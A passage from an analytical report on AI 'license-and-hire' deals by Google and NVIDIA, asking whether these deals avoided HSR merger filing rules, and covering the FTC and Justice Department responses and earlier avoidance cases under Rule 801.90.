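Windsurf's investors received cash from the license fee but kept their shares, according to PYMNTS, whereas Character.AI's investors gave up theirs in the buyout. Google's payment to Windsurf therefore looks less like the price of a whole company than its payment to Character.AI did.

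The Windsurf deal shows the effect of the filing rules unusually well because two large AI companies tried to get much the same team and technology within about two months, one by purchase and the other by license.

| | OpenAI's planned purchase | Google's deal |
|---|---|---|
| Reported price | $3 billion | About $2.4 billion, possibly including employees' pay |
| Staff | The whole company | Both founders and some of the research staff |
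| Technology | Ownership | Non-exclusive license |
| Products and customers | To OpenAI | Stayed with Windsurf |
| HSR filing | Required, unless an exemption applied | Not required, on the FTC staff's view |

In 2025 the size-of-transaction threshold was $126.4 million. Windsurf's last valuation was about ten times that, and OpenAI's offer was more than twenty times. If Google had bought Windsurf at either price, it would have had to notify the agencies and wait, unless an exemption applied. This is true regardless of how much of the $2.4 billion went to employees, because both figures are for the whole company.

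### Why Google used the same structure again

In a statement to Fortune, Google said it was excited to hire "some top AI coding talent" to advance its work in "agentic coding," in which AI carries out programming tasks in many steps with little supervision. PYMNTS reported that the new team would work on Google's Gemini project. This explains why Google wanted Windsurf's researchers and might not have wanted its sales staff or customers, but not why Google licensed the technology instead of buying it.

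In its summary of Reuters' coverage, PYMNTS wrote that technology companies increasingly use such deals to strengthen their AI while "sidestepping regulatory hurdles" that purchases often trigger, and gave Google's agreement with Character.AI as an example. The U.S. Senate letter of February 2026 described Google's deal with Windsurf, along with similar ones by Meta and NVIDIA, as "de facto mergers" apparently meant to bypass scrutiny.

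The reporters and senators inferred from the structure of the deals, and from how many companies had adopted it, that Google wanted to avoid merger review. They cited no document or statement in which Google gave this as its reason. The inference is reasonable, because the agencies would have reviewed a purchase of Windsurf while the Justice Department was asking a court to break up Google. But it is weaker evidence than the internal documents that investigators could demand.

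None of these accounts explains how Google weighed the Character.AI investigation when it made the Windsurf deal. The investigation did not legally prevent Google from signing another license. In July 2025 the Justice Department had not accused Google of anything, and FTC staff had not withdrawn their position on non-exclusive licenses. Google again announced that it was taking no stake, a feature it had emphasized in defending the Character.AI agreement.

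The notice requirement might not have applied to Windsurf even if Mehta had already imposed it. It covered companies with a generative AI product, which the final judgment defines as one that mainly answers questions on a wide variety of topics. A coding assistant may not fit that definition. If it did not, the Justice Department would have had no more warning of the Windsurf deal than of the Character.AI agreement.

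## January to March 2026: the Hume AI deal and the agencies' public warnings

On December 24, 2025, the chipmaker NVIDIA made a license-and-hire deal with Groq, a startup that designs chips for inference, which is running an AI model after it has been trained. The deal was several times larger than any of Google's. Groq announced that NVIDIA would take a non-exclusive license to its inference technology, and that Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other employees would move to NVIDIA to keep developing it. Groq would remain independent under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and continue to run its cloud service.

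CNBC reported the same day that NVIDIA was buying Groq for $20 billion. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025) traces that figure to Alex Davis, who runs Disruptive, one of Groq's investors. The reported price was nearly three times Groq's previous valuation of close to $7 billion.

NVIDIA's annual report gave a lower total. According to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), NVIDIA paid $13 billion at closing and owed another $4 billion within a year. Pay promised to the employees who moved might explain part of the gap, since accounting rules usually treat such pay as an expense, not part of the price.

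NVIDIA recorded $2.5 billion of the price as technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill. Goodwill is what remains of a price after the buyer has valued everything it can identify separately. It includes the value of an experienced team, because US accounting rules don't let a buyer record an acquired business's employees as a separate asset. The same rules let a company record goodwill only when it has acquired a business rather than a few assets.

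NVIDIA accounted for the deal as the acquisition of a business and attributed about 85 percent of the price to something other than identifiable technology. The HSR Act has its own definitions, so this does not prove that NVIDIA had to file, but it would interest an official examining the deal's substance under Rule 801.90. The payments to Inflection and Character.AI had already raised the suspicion that the fee in such deals pays for much more than a license, and NVIDIA's accounting supports it.

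Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal argued against NVIDIA's deal with Groq in a letter to NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on March 19, 2026. Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote that NVIDIA controlled roughly 90 percent of the market for high-end data center GPUs, the general-purpose chips that most AI developers rely on, but faced more competition in inference, where Groq was an emerging threat. They argued that a non-exclusive license meant little once Groq's key employees had left, because its technology would fall behind and other companies would have less reason to license it. NVIDIA had announced an inference processor that used Groq's technology on March 16, less than three months after the deal.

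The two senators asked Huang why NVIDIA had not bought Groq outright and whether it had chosen the deal's structure "to avoid antitrust scrutiny." They requested answers by April 3, but their letter did not legally require NVIDIA to reply.

### Google's deal with Hume AI

Google's next license-and-hire deal, with the New York startup Hume AI, came about four weeks after NVIDIA's and involved roughly eight people. Hume makes voice software that detects and responds to emotion in a person's speech. The company trains its models on real conversations in which experts have marked the emotional cues.

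Hume AI (2026) announced the deal on January 22 in a press release mainly about its new chief executive, Andrew Ettinger. The release's only sentence on the terms said that Hume had agreed to "non-exclusively license certain technologies to Google" and that its co-founder and previous chief executive, Alan Cowen, had joined Google. PYMNTS's *Google Recruits Hume CEO Alan Cowen to Bolster Voice AI Efforts*, summarizing a report in Wired, adds that several of Hume's top engineers went with him to Google DeepMind. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind goes on acquisition spree with three AI deals* says there were around seven of them and that they would work on Gemini's voice features.

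Hume planned to keep training its own models and to release new ones within weeks, whereas Character.AI had been expected to stop building its own after its deal with Google. But Hume was also moving toward selling data, annotation and testing to other AI developers. Ettinger, who came from Appen, which supplies data to AI laboratories, forecast more than $100 million in revenue from such work in 2026, not counting the agreement with Google.

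Neither company disclosed what Google paid, which technologies the license covered, or whether Hume passed any of the money on to its investors. Readers therefore cannot compare the payment with the value of the whole company, although they can for Character.AI.

It is also unclear whether Google would have had to notify the agencies if it had bought Hume. The 2025 size-of-transaction threshold of $126.4 million still applied in January. Hume had raised $74 million, according to eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026), but a startup can be worth much more or less than it has raised. At a price between the two main thresholds, notification would also have depended on the size-of-person test. That test uses a company's existing financial statements, so Ettinger's forecast doesn't show whether Hume would have met it.

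The Decoder nevertheless called the deal "a covert takeover with extra steps," and eWeek wrote that such structures let large companies hire valuable people without the oversight that usually comes with a purchase. It was reasonable to infer that the Windsurf deal avoided such oversight, but the same inference about Hume rests on an assumption about the price, which nobody has published.

In the same week, Google bought Common Sense Machines outright. The Massachusetts startup has around 12 employees and builds AI models that turn flat images into 3D objects. Its team also joined Google DeepMind. The Decoder reports that investors had last valued the company at $15 million, and that Google did not disclose the price. The purchase needed no filing unless Google paid more than eight times that valuation.

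The two deals could fit a pattern in which Google buys a startup when there is no review to avoid and takes a license when there might be one, but they also fit a more ordinary explanation. Common Sense Machines was little more than the team that Google wanted. Hume had a growing business with other AI developers, who might not have wanted to buy from a Google subsidiary, so Google would have had a commercial reason to leave Hume independent even without merger review. Scale AI, which prepares training data, had recently lost a customer in a similar way. According to the February letter from the U.S. Senate, Google had been Scale AI's largest customer but cut ties with it after Meta bought 49 percent of the company in June 2025.

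### Warnings from the FTC and the Justice Department

By the time Hume announced its deal, two FTC officials had spoken publicly about license-and-hire deals. Commissioner Mark Meador spoke on January 15 at an antitrust conference in Palo Alto. In his *Keynote Address* (2026), he said that people had received "enormous payouts for abandoning their startups" to join some of the most powerful companies in technology. He added that companies "may be attempting" to structure these arrangements to avoid merger review.

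Meador also worried that a dominant company might hire researchers mainly to keep them away from its competitors, which he called "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor." He took the idea from *Acquihires in the Technology Sector*, an article by the economic consultancy Analysis Group that considers the possible benefits of such deals as well as the harms. Google's deals are poor examples of this harm, because Google made Noam Shazeer of Character.AI a co-lead of Gemini and hired Hume's engineers to improve a product it was already selling.

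Meador said courts had long dealt with predatory hiring and with purchases of young competitors, and he did not call for new law. He said the agencies should look "past formal transaction structure" and ask whether a deal harms innovation or access to specialized talent. Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026) reports that he also warned companies against "creative deal structures" and said the FTC could examine a deal that nobody had filed, a power the agency already had.

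In the speech, Meador committed himself to a way of analyzing these deals, but he announced no investigation and proposed no rule, and one commissioner cannot bind the FTC. He also promised "predictability" and criticized the agency's previous leaders for leaving companies to guess what the law required. That promise would make it awkward to penalize a company for relying on advice that FTC staff had been giving since at least 2002.

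The next day, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Bloomberg Television that the agency was "beginning to examine these acqui-hires" to make sure that companies were not using them to avoid merger review, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). The FTC had already subpoenaed Microsoft and Inflection over the same issue in 2024, under Ferguson's predecessor.

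According to WilmerHale's client note *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry*, Ferguson said in the interview that the FTC was examining whether the HSR Act requires companies to report such deals when they are large enough, and whether some unreported deals break the rule against structuring a transaction to avoid a filing. He did not think the agency could write a "one-size-fits-all rule," but said it would consider issuing "additional guidance here in the coming months." Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* reports that he acknowledged that the Act applies only when a company acquires "assets or stock," and that the hard part is deciding when hiring a team amounts to that.

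Ferguson committed the FTC to looking at these deals and deciding whether to say more about them. He did not accuse any company of breaking the law or promise to bring a case. In response to his remarks, WilmerHale advised companies to consider writing down their reasons whenever they decided not to report a deal that would meet the thresholds if it counted as a purchase of assets. Such a record could help a company show that it had acted in good faith, but it could also give investigators evidence of why the company chose the structure.

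Singh reports in *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* that Ferguson blamed the Biden administration, saying its aggressive antitrust enforcement had led companies to make more of these deals. His explanation holds only if the companies were trying to avoid review. It does not fit the timing especially well, since Google's deals with Windsurf and Hume and NVIDIA's with Groq all came after President Biden left office. Companies may have expected the new administration to be just as strict, or may have had other reasons for using the structure.

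One such reason is speed. *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*, a reply to the two officials from the think tank American Action Forum, argues that a company can put new employees to work much faster than it can complete a traditional acquisition, and that this could bring large benefits in a field where competitors quickly overtake the leaders. The argument is plausible, but much of the time saved is time the agencies would have spent on a review, so whether the public gains from the speed depends on whether the review would have found a problem.

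On February 4, Warren, Blumenthal and fellow Democratic senator Ron Wyden wrote to Ferguson and to Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. They asked both agencies to examine license-and-hire deals and "block or reverse them should they violate antitrust law." The senators did not claim to know that any of the deals they called "de facto mergers" was illegal, and they didn't mention Hume. They also said Ferguson had announced that the FTC "will investigate Big Tech acquihires," which is firmer than what he had said.

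The senators relied on Rule 801.90. When they quoted it, they replaced its references to the HSR Act with "antitrust law" in brackets, which makes the rule sound broader than it is. The rule can establish that a company should have notified the agencies, but not that a deal harmed competition. To block or reverse a deal on that ground, an agency would have to prove its case under Section 7 or another antitrust law. Senators can press the agencies to bring such a case but cannot order them to.

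By March, Omeed Assefi was running the Antitrust Division as acting assistant attorney general. On March 18 he told Reuters reporter Jody Godoy that conduct that appeared aimed at getting around merger review was "more of a red flag" to him than taking part and complying. He suggested that companies had little to fear from filing because the department could end its review early if a deal raised no competitive issues.

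Assefi declined to discuss particular companies or current matters, so he did not say whether the department was still investigating Google's agreement with Character.AI. He described how he would regard a company's motives but did not commit the department to any action. He also did not address the difficulty Ferguson had acknowledged. A company that follows the FTC staff's position would say it has complied, because on that view the HSR Act required nothing of it.

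Five days later, in *Antitrust for Digital Markets* (2026), Meador said these deals cause harm "functionally similar" to that of a dominant company buying a young competitor, because a potential rival disappears and the dominant company absorbs its abilities. This argument fits Google's deals better than his earlier point about hiring people to keep them from competitors, because it can apply even when the acquirer makes good use of everyone it hires. It still requires evidence that the startup was a potential rival.

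He also said that companies can design such deals "to fall below premerger notification thresholds." This is only technically true, since NVIDIA's $17 billion and Google's $2.4 billion payment for Windsurf were far above every threshold, but in the FTC staff's view none of that money counted. To require notice of these deals, the FTC would have to change what counts as an acquisition or persuade a court that the existing rules already cover them.

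### The request for public comment

The FTC was about to reconsider its merger rules anyway, because it had lost a lawsuit over its longer merger filing form, which took effect on February 10, 2025. A federal court in eastern Texas struck down the form on February 12, 2026, in a case brought by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The FTC appealed six days later, and on March 19 the appeals court refused to keep the form in force during the appeal.

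By then, agency staff had reviewed more than 3,000 filings under the new rules. Companies could now return to the pre-2025 form, though they could still submit the longer one. The FTC still considered the earlier form, which is nearly 50 years old, insufficient for reviewing modern mergers.

The ruling had no direct effect on license-and-hire deals. A company fills in the form only when it has to file, so the agencies would not have learned about the Groq or Hume deals from either version. But the FTC was now considering new rules regardless of the appeal's outcome, and it could use them to address other gaps in merger review.

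On March 25, the FTC and the Justice Department asked the public what those rules should say. Their request contains 24 numbered questions, most of them about the costs and benefits of the form. It also covers six broader topics, including foreign investors, defense contractors and purchases of single-family homes. License-and-hire deals come under a topic called "Non-Traditional Transaction Structures."

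The agencies wrote that they had seen an "uptick" in unreported deals that have "the practical effect of eliminating a market participant." Some combine a license with the hiring of a startup's staff and leave the startup "intact but not competitively viable." Others use convertible securities, which an investor can later exchange for voting shares. Companies may not have to file until the exchange, and the agencies complained that by then the deal has already removed a competitor from the market.

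The agencies were "concerned that some of these transactions may be structured to avoid" reporting, and said they were evaluating whether to change the form and the HSR rules to cover such deals, including "certain" purchases and sales of non-exclusive licenses. Covering those licenses would depart from what FTC staff had told companies for years, that a non-exclusive license was not an acquisition. The agencies also called the startup in such a deal the "Acquired Person," the HSR rules' term for the company on the selling side of an acquisition, though they put the term in quotation marks.

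In Question 13, the agencies ask the public to identify investment strategies that allow investors to evade the filing requirements. Part (b) is the only question that mentions license-and-hire deals. In it, the agencies ask whether the current HSR rules "adequately capture licensing agreements, acquihires, reverse acquihires," and other possible structures, and if so, how.

The wording left open whether companies had been breaking the existing rules or those rules did not cover their deals. If the rules already applied to Google's agreement with Character.AI, the government could seek penalties for Google's failure to file, whereas a new rule would apply only to later deals. The agencies gave no sign that they had settled on an answer, and by asking the question they avoided taking a position that a company could quote against them in court.

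The request for comment did not change the rules, so after March 25 companies had the same filing duties as before, and the FTC staff's letters on hiring and non-exclusive licenses still stood. To change the rules, the FTC would normally have to propose a text, take comments and adopt a final version. Companies could then challenge that version in court, as they had challenged the form. The guidance Ferguson had mentioned in January could come sooner, because the staff's position on licenses is only informal.

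Either way, the FTC would have to specify which deals a rule covered. The law firm Davis Polk pointed out in *Antitrust agencies request public comment* (2026) that acquihires and non-exclusive licenses are hard to define. A broad rule could bring in many filings for ordinary business that nobody reports today, such as the software and patent licenses that large companies regularly grant one another and the engineers they regularly hire from one another. A rule that covered only deals combining a license with hiring would catch fewer harmless deals, but the FTC would have to decide how many employees must move, how soon, and whether a founder counts for more than an engineer. Companies could then plan around those limits. Google hired Hume's chief executive and about seven engineers, so a rule that required most of the staff to leave might well not have covered the deal.

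On March 26, the day after the agencies published their request, the FTC's top antitrust official said that reverse acquihires appear designed solely to avoid merger reporting requirements, according to *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (Koenig, 2026). The request had said only that "some" deals "may be" structured that way. The official's claim is close to what the government would have to show about a company's purpose under Rule 801.90. But a general statement about the structure is not evidence of why a particular company used it, and the Hume deal shows how a startup's customers could give a company a different reason.

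The agencies gave the public until May 26, 2026, to reply. Google DeepMind reached its agreement with Contextual AI that month, with the filing rules unchanged.

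## May 2026: the Contextual AI agreement

Contextual AI sold software that lets a language model answer questions from a company's own documents. A model on its own answers from what it learned in training, which would not include a chipmaker's internal manuals, for example, and it may make something up when it doesn't know. Contextual AI's product relied on retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. When an employee asks a question, the software searches the company's files for relevant passages and passes them to the language model along with the question. The model then bases its answer on those passages.

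Douwe Kiela, the chief executive, was on the Meta research team that invented RAG in 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Contextual AI nabs $80M for its ‘RAG 2.0’ platform* (2024). He had also worked at Microsoft Research and at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. He founded Contextual AI in 2023 with Amanpreet Singh, a colleague from Meta and Hugging Face, who became its chief technology officer.

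Businesses often built RAG systems by connecting a search component to a language model that someone else had trained separately. Kiela and Singh's company, Contextual AI, trained the two together and called this RAG 2.0. In its 2024 funding announcement, the company said this was more accurate than "Frankenstein's RAG," its name for systems assembled from separate parts. The announcement included no measurements, but it named customers. Qualcomm, whose own prototypes had not been accurate enough to use, had signed a multi-year contract for a tool to help its engineers search tens of thousands of technical documents. The bank HSBC planned to use the software for research and internal procedures.

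Contextual AI announced the $80 million funding round on August 1, 2024, the day before Character.AI announced its agreement with Google. The venture capital firm Greycroft led the round. Other investors included Bain Capital Ventures, Lightspeed, Jeff Bezos's investment company, and the investment arms of NVIDIA, Snowflake and HSBC. Contextual AI did not name Alphabet among its investors or disclose the valuation.

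Contextual AI was still releasing products in January 2026, when it launched Agent Composer, a tool for building AI agents that carry out engineering tasks for semiconductor, aerospace and manufacturing companies (Contextual AI, 2026).

### What Google and Contextual AI agreed

The deal became public on May 19, 2026, when Bloomberg and Reuters reported that Google DeepMind was hiring more than 20 researchers, including Kiela, and licensing Contextual AI's technology. Both outlets relied entirely on unnamed sources. Bloomberg cited several people familiar with the matter, and Reuters cited one. Google declined to comment to Reuters, and Contextual AI did not immediately respond.

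Bloomberg reported a price of roughly $100 million, while Reuters reported between $80 million and $90 million. Bloomberg's sources may have rounded up or counted something that Reuters' source left out. Both reports describe the money as a payment to Contextual AI, so any salaries and stock that Google offered the researchers were presumably additional.

It is not publicly known whether the license is non-exclusive. Reuters described the Character.AI and Windsurf licenses as non-exclusive, but wrote only that Google would license Contextual AI's technology. The license is probably non-exclusive, as FTC staff use the term, because Google's three earlier licenses all were and because Contextual AI seems to have stayed in business after the deal, which would be difficult if it had given up the right to use its own software. Only the contract could confirm this.

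Neither company is known to have announced the terms since. The fullest account of what remained at Contextual AI is in *Forget RAG Pipelines*, an undated, unsourced page by the conference organizer AI Engineer. According to its profile of the company, the remaining product team was to stay under an interim chief executive, Jay Chen. Google had divided Character.AI in much the same way, hiring researchers and leaving most of the people who ran the product.

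Chen joined Contextual AI as vice president of marketing. HumanX's *Jay Chen*, a conference speaker profile, describes him as leading the company "through its next phase of growth." The page also advertises the 2027 conference, which suggests that Contextual AI was still operating some time after the deal, but it does not show how many employees or customers remained.

It is unclear when Chen took over. S&P Global's *Next in Tech* (2026), a podcast episode from March 3, introduced Kiela as chief executive, and both news reports still gave him that title in May. But Neo4j's *Emil Eifrem at HumanX 2026*, an undated conference session page, lists Chen as interim chief executive. Kiela may have stepped down before the deal became public, or Neo4j may have written or updated the page afterward.

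### Would buying the company have required a filing?

In its report on the deal, Reuters wrote that license-and-hire deals need no antitrust review, "unlike acquisitions that would give the buyer a controlling stake," and repeated Omeed Assefi's "red flag" remark from March. However, many purchases of whole companies are also too small to require a filing, and Google's would have been one of them if it had bought Contextual AI at the reported price.

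The HSR size-of-transaction threshold in May 2026 was $133.9 million. Google's payment was about 75 percent of that on Bloomberg's figure and 60 to 67 percent on Reuters'. Whether a purchase at the same price would have exceeded the threshold depends on how the HSR rules value the acquisition. Rule 801.10 values shares and assets differently.

Shares in a private company are normally valued at the agreed price. If the buyer and seller have not settled the price, for example because part of it depends on future sales, the buyer uses the shares' fair market value. Assets are valued at fair market value if that is higher than the price. The buyer's board, or someone it appoints, estimates fair market value in good faith.

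Lindsay, Stilson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Increase in HSR Reportability Thresholds and Filing Fees and Other HSR Developments* that the buyer must also count any of the company's shares it already owns. This could matter when a large company buys a startup it has invested in, but Alphabet was not among Contextual AI's announced investors.

If Google had bought all the shares in Contextual AI for $100 million, the purchase would have counted as $100 million, even if investors had valued the company at several times that in 2024. Google could have owned the whole company, including the product and the Qualcomm contract, as soon as the parties signed, without having to notify the agencies or wait.

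Google could also have bought only the technology and hired the researchers separately, which is closer to what it did. Because technology is an asset, its fair market value would have mattered. Google would have had to file only if the technology was worth more than $133.9 million, at least a third more than it reportedly paid for the license and the researchers' move combined. Buyers and sellers who negotiate freely usually agree on a price near market value, though Contextual AI might have accepted much less if it was desperate for money.

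Rule 801.90, under which the agencies look past devices for avoiding a filing, would probably not change the result. If officials disregarded the license and treated the deal as a purchase of the company, the price would still be $100 million or less. The changes the agencies were considering that spring would not have made much difference either. Even if the FTC had already counted non-exclusive licenses as assets, a license at this price would have stayed below the threshold unless its fair market value was much higher.

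The structure may still have protected Google by making a challenge under Section 7 harder. The government would have to prove that Google had acquired something through the license-and-hire deal, which it would not have to do for a purchase, even an unreported one. This advantage is separate from avoiding a lengthy review before closing.

### What the whole company might have cost

All of this assumes that Google could have bought the whole company for what it paid for the license and the researchers. Contextual AI's shareholders might have asked for more, since the startup kept its product, its customers and whatever cash was left from 2024, and a buyer would have had to pay for those too. The total price would exceed the threshold if those assets were worth more than about $34 million, using Bloomberg's figure for the deal, or about $54 million, using Reuters' lowest figure.

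The 2024 funding round also suggests a higher price. Contextual AI did not announce a valuation, but the size of the round limits what it could have been. If investors paid $80 million for a fifth of the company, that would value it at $400 million.

| Share of the company that $80 million bought | Valuation this implies | Filing for a purchase at that price in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | About $133 million | Not required |
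| 40 percent | $200 million | Only if the parties met the size-of-person test |
| 20 percent | $400 million | Only if the parties met the size-of-person test |
| 10 percent | $800 million | Required, unless an exemption applied |

Venture capital investors rarely take as much as 60 percent of a startup in one round, because founders left with such a small share would have less reason to stay. The 2024 valuation was therefore almost certainly above $133.9 million. If the investors received less than about 15 percent, the valuation was above $535.5 million, and a purchase at that price would have required a filing regardless of the size of the parties.

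Between those two figures, the result depends on Contextual AI's finances. According to Lindsay and colleagues, when a large company buys one that does not manufacture anything, the smaller company generally meets the size-of-person test if it has at least $26.8 million in total assets or $267.8 million in annual sales. Contextual AI sold software, so the result probably depended on how much money it had left.

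Contextual AI had raised $80 million about 21 months before the deal. To have less than $26.8 million of that left, it would have had to spend over $53 million more than it earned, or about $2.5 million a month. A startup that trained its own models and had staff in Mountain View, New York and London could have spent that much. If Contextual AI did, and had few other assets, Google could have paid as much as $535.5 million for it without notifying the antitrust agencies.

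Cash also affects the price, because a buyer of a company's shares also gets its cash. If Google's $100 million was a fair price for the license and the researchers, and Contextual AI still had $26.8 million in cash, just enough to meet the test, the company would have been worth at least $126.8 million. Its product and customers would then have needed to add only about $7.1 million to push it over the threshold. On these assumptions, a purchase could well have needed a filing. A filing would have been much less likely to be necessary if the startup had nearly run out of money.

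The 2024 valuation is only a rough guide to what shareholders would have accepted in 2026. A venture capital valuation counts every share as worth as much as the newest ones, even though the newest usually carry the right to be repaid first if the company is sold. Google's payment was probably well below the 2024 valuation, since the two could match only if the investors had bought at least 80 percent of the company. By contrast, Google paid Character.AI about three times its last valuation and Windsurf almost twice.

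The lower payment has two possible explanations. Contextual AI may have lost much of its value since 2024, in which case a purchase of the whole company for around $100 million is realistic and Google had no filing to avoid. Or Google may have paid less because it took only part of what made the company valuable. The second explanation is consistent with the argument that Google avoided a review, but supporting it would take evidence that isn't public about the company's finances and any price the two companies discussed for a full purchase.

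Google also had reasons unrelated to merger review to prefer a license. With a license, it would not have to support Contextual AI's customers or keep selling software that might overlap with its own. Buying the startup would not have guaranteed that its researchers joined Google. Obhan and Chimni (2026) argue in *The company is not the capability* that buying an AI company, its code or its intellectual property may not secure the continuing ability to develop the technology. A buyer therefore needs the key researchers to agree to join whether it buys the company or licenses its technology, and once they have agreed, the rest of the company may be worth little to it.

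### Alphabet's four deals compared

Alphabet paid Contextual AI far less than it paid Character.AI and Windsurf. That difference matters more than the deals' similar structure in judging whether Alphabet was avoiding antitrust review.

| Startup and date | People hired | Reported payment | License | Payment compared with the threshold at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, August 2024 | Both founders and about 30 researchers | $2.7 billion to $3 billion | Non-exclusive | About 23 to 25 times $119.5 million |
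| Windsurf, July 2025 | Both founders and some research and development staff | About $2.4 billion, possibly including employees' pay | Non-exclusive | Up to 19 times $126.4 million |
| Hume AI, January 2026 | The chief executive and around seven engineers | Not disclosed | Non-exclusive | Unknown; the threshold was $126.4 million |
| Contextual AI, May 2026 | More than 20 researchers, including the chief executive | $80 million to $100 million | Not disclosed whether exclusive | 60 to 75 percent of $133.9 million |

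The argument that Google avoided a review fits the Character.AI agreement best. Google funded a buyout of every share, so a purchase would almost certainly have cost far more than the threshold.

Windsurf comes close behind. The payment did not buy the whole company, but OpenAI's offer and Windsurf's 2024 valuation were both high enough that the size of the parties would not have mattered.

In both cases, Google gained time and certainty by not filing. The filing fee would have been a minor expense. Lindsay and colleagues list a fee of $850,000 under the 2025 schedule for deals in Windsurf's price range, which is less than 0.05 percent of what Google paid.

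A company that wrongly fails to file also risks a penalty of up to $53,088 a day, according to Lindsay and colleagues in January 2026. That is about $19 million a year, less than 1 percent of what Google paid Character.AI. Penalties can be larger when the government alleges many violations. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued the investment firm KKR over 16 transactions, two of which it had allegedly failed to report at all, and the maximum penalty exceeded $650 million. KKR denied that the department had a valid case and argued, among other things, that the government's guidance on the HSR Act was unconstitutionally vague. The court had not ruled on KKR's motion to dismiss when Lindsay and colleagues wrote.

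The daily penalty alone would be a weak reason for a company with Google's resources to choose a slower structure, especially since the FTC staff's letters supported Google's decision not to file.

Hume can't be classified with any confidence because nobody has published the payment. Contextual AI is the weakest of the four examples on the available figures. It counts as a deal that escaped merger review only if buying the whole company would have cost at least a third more than Bloomberg's figure. Contextual AI would also have needed enough assets to meet the size-of-person test, unless the price would have been above $535.5 million.

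The agencies may still have good reason to want notice of deals this small, since a startup can matter to competition before it is worth much. The notice requirement that Judge Mehta rejected had no minimum size, but it still might not have covered Contextual AI or Windsurf. Contextual AI's software, which answers questions from a customer's own files, may not fit the final judgment's definition of a generative AI product.

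## The dispute over whether existing merger rules already cover these deals

The agencies stopped taking comments on their merger rules on May 26, 2026, a week after the Contextual AI deal became public. By then, lawyers, trade groups and scholars were arguing over whether the existing rules require companies to report license-and-hire deals, a question the agencies had left open in March.

Koenig (2026), in *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'*, reported that a senior member of the agency's antitrust staff had already argued on March 19 that the deals clearly amount to acquisitions of assets. Kowarski (2026), in *Reverse acqui-hires may require US notification, FTC official warns*, reported a warning the same day that companies that do not file could be violating both the HSR Act and the Clayton Act. The FTC's Premerger Notification Office had told lawyers the opposite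 for more than 20 years. In June, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was more cautious, saying that the agency had put its questions to the public "to try to get more information" (MLex, 2026).

The dispute is partly over whether companies use the license-and-hire structure to avoid filing, which Rule 801.90 prohibits. It is also over whether the large company acquires an "asset" when it hires a startup's team and licenses its technology.

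### Rule 801.90 and the FTC staff's test

Rule 801.90 covers any transaction or device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" with the HSR Act. Officials must disregard it and look at "the substance of the transaction" to decide whether the companies had to file.

In a 2019 post about a case against Canon and Toshiba, FTC staff said that not every legitimate business reason for a deal's structure protects a company. They ask what benefit motivated the structure, and whether that benefit comes from avoiding or delaying the merger filing. If it does, they consider the structure an avoidance device, even if the company had a respectable reason to hurry. But a company that chooses a structure for tax savings unrelated to the filing may avoid the filing as a side effect without breaking the rule.

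Staff also said that a company that meant to avoid review has broken the rule only if the deal is, in substance, one that the Act requires companies to report. They gave the example of an investor who deliberately buys less stock than the reporting threshold. The investor may want to avoid review, but the purchase is in fact below the threshold.

For license-and-hire deals, the first condition may be the easier one to prove. A company that chose the structure so that engineers could start work without a waiting period would have a motive that depends on not filing. But officials would then have to say what the deal was in substance. If it was still a non-exclusive license and some job offers, Rule 801.90 would not require a filing, because the FTC staff's letters treat neither as reportable.

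### The avoidance cases

The government has seldom enforced Rule 801.90. The companies and investors in its main cases settled, so courts have said little about how far the rule extends. All of these cases involved share purchases, and the disputes were about who really owned the shares, when, or at what price.

Three cases from April 1988 involved investors quietly building stakes in public companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that the size-of-transaction threshold was then only $15 million, so an investor could reach it long before owning 5 percent of a company, the level at which securities law required public disclosure. An HSR filing would have revealed the plan, because the investor also had to notify the company. The investors therefore had an investment bank buy the additional shares. Under a "put-call" agreement, the bank could later require the investor to buy those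 shares, and the investor could require the bank to sell them. The government argued that the bank was merely the investor's agent and that the investor had therefore crossed the threshold without filing. Donald Trump, one of the investors, agreed to pay $750,000.

Beazer, a British construction company, used a partnership to buy shares in Koppers, an American chemical and construction company. In 1987 Beazer bought $14.8 million of Koppers stock, just under the threshold. It also formed a partnership with two financial institutions, and the partnership bought more. No partner held half of the partnership, and it was too new to have a regular balance sheet, so on paper it did not meet the size-of-person test. Beazer later filed for a public offer to buy Koppers, and in January 1989 it took over the two institutions' shares under put-call agreements made in advance. The agencies sued in 1992,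 and Beazer paid $760,000.

Toshiba's sale of its medical equipment subsidiary to Canon in 2016 was much larger. Toshiba, which was in financial trouble, needed to record the proceeds before its fiscal year ended on March 31, too soon to complete merger review. It transferred the subsidiary's voting shares to a new company for about $900. Canon paid Toshiba $6.1 billion for a single nonvoting share and options to acquire the voting shares later. Canon then filed for merger review, obtained clearance and exercised its options in December.

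The government alleged that Canon had really bought the subsidiary in March. Toshiba already had its money, and the new company would neither gain nor lose if the subsidiary's value changed. The FTC (2019) announced that Canon and Toshiba would pay $2.5 million each. Staff wrote in their post that Toshiba's need for cash may have been legitimate, but that the structure met it only by delaying the filing.

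The newest case, against Edwards Lifesciences and Genesis MedTech, came after most of the arguments about license-and-hire deals had appeared. In July 2024, when the reporting threshold was $119.5 million, Edwards bought JC Medical, a heart valve developer, from Genesis for $115 million plus possible later payments. Edwards also agreed to invest $25 million in nonvoting shares of Genesis, which don't count toward the threshold. The government alleged that the $25 million was part of the price of JC Medical, which would bring the total to $140 million.

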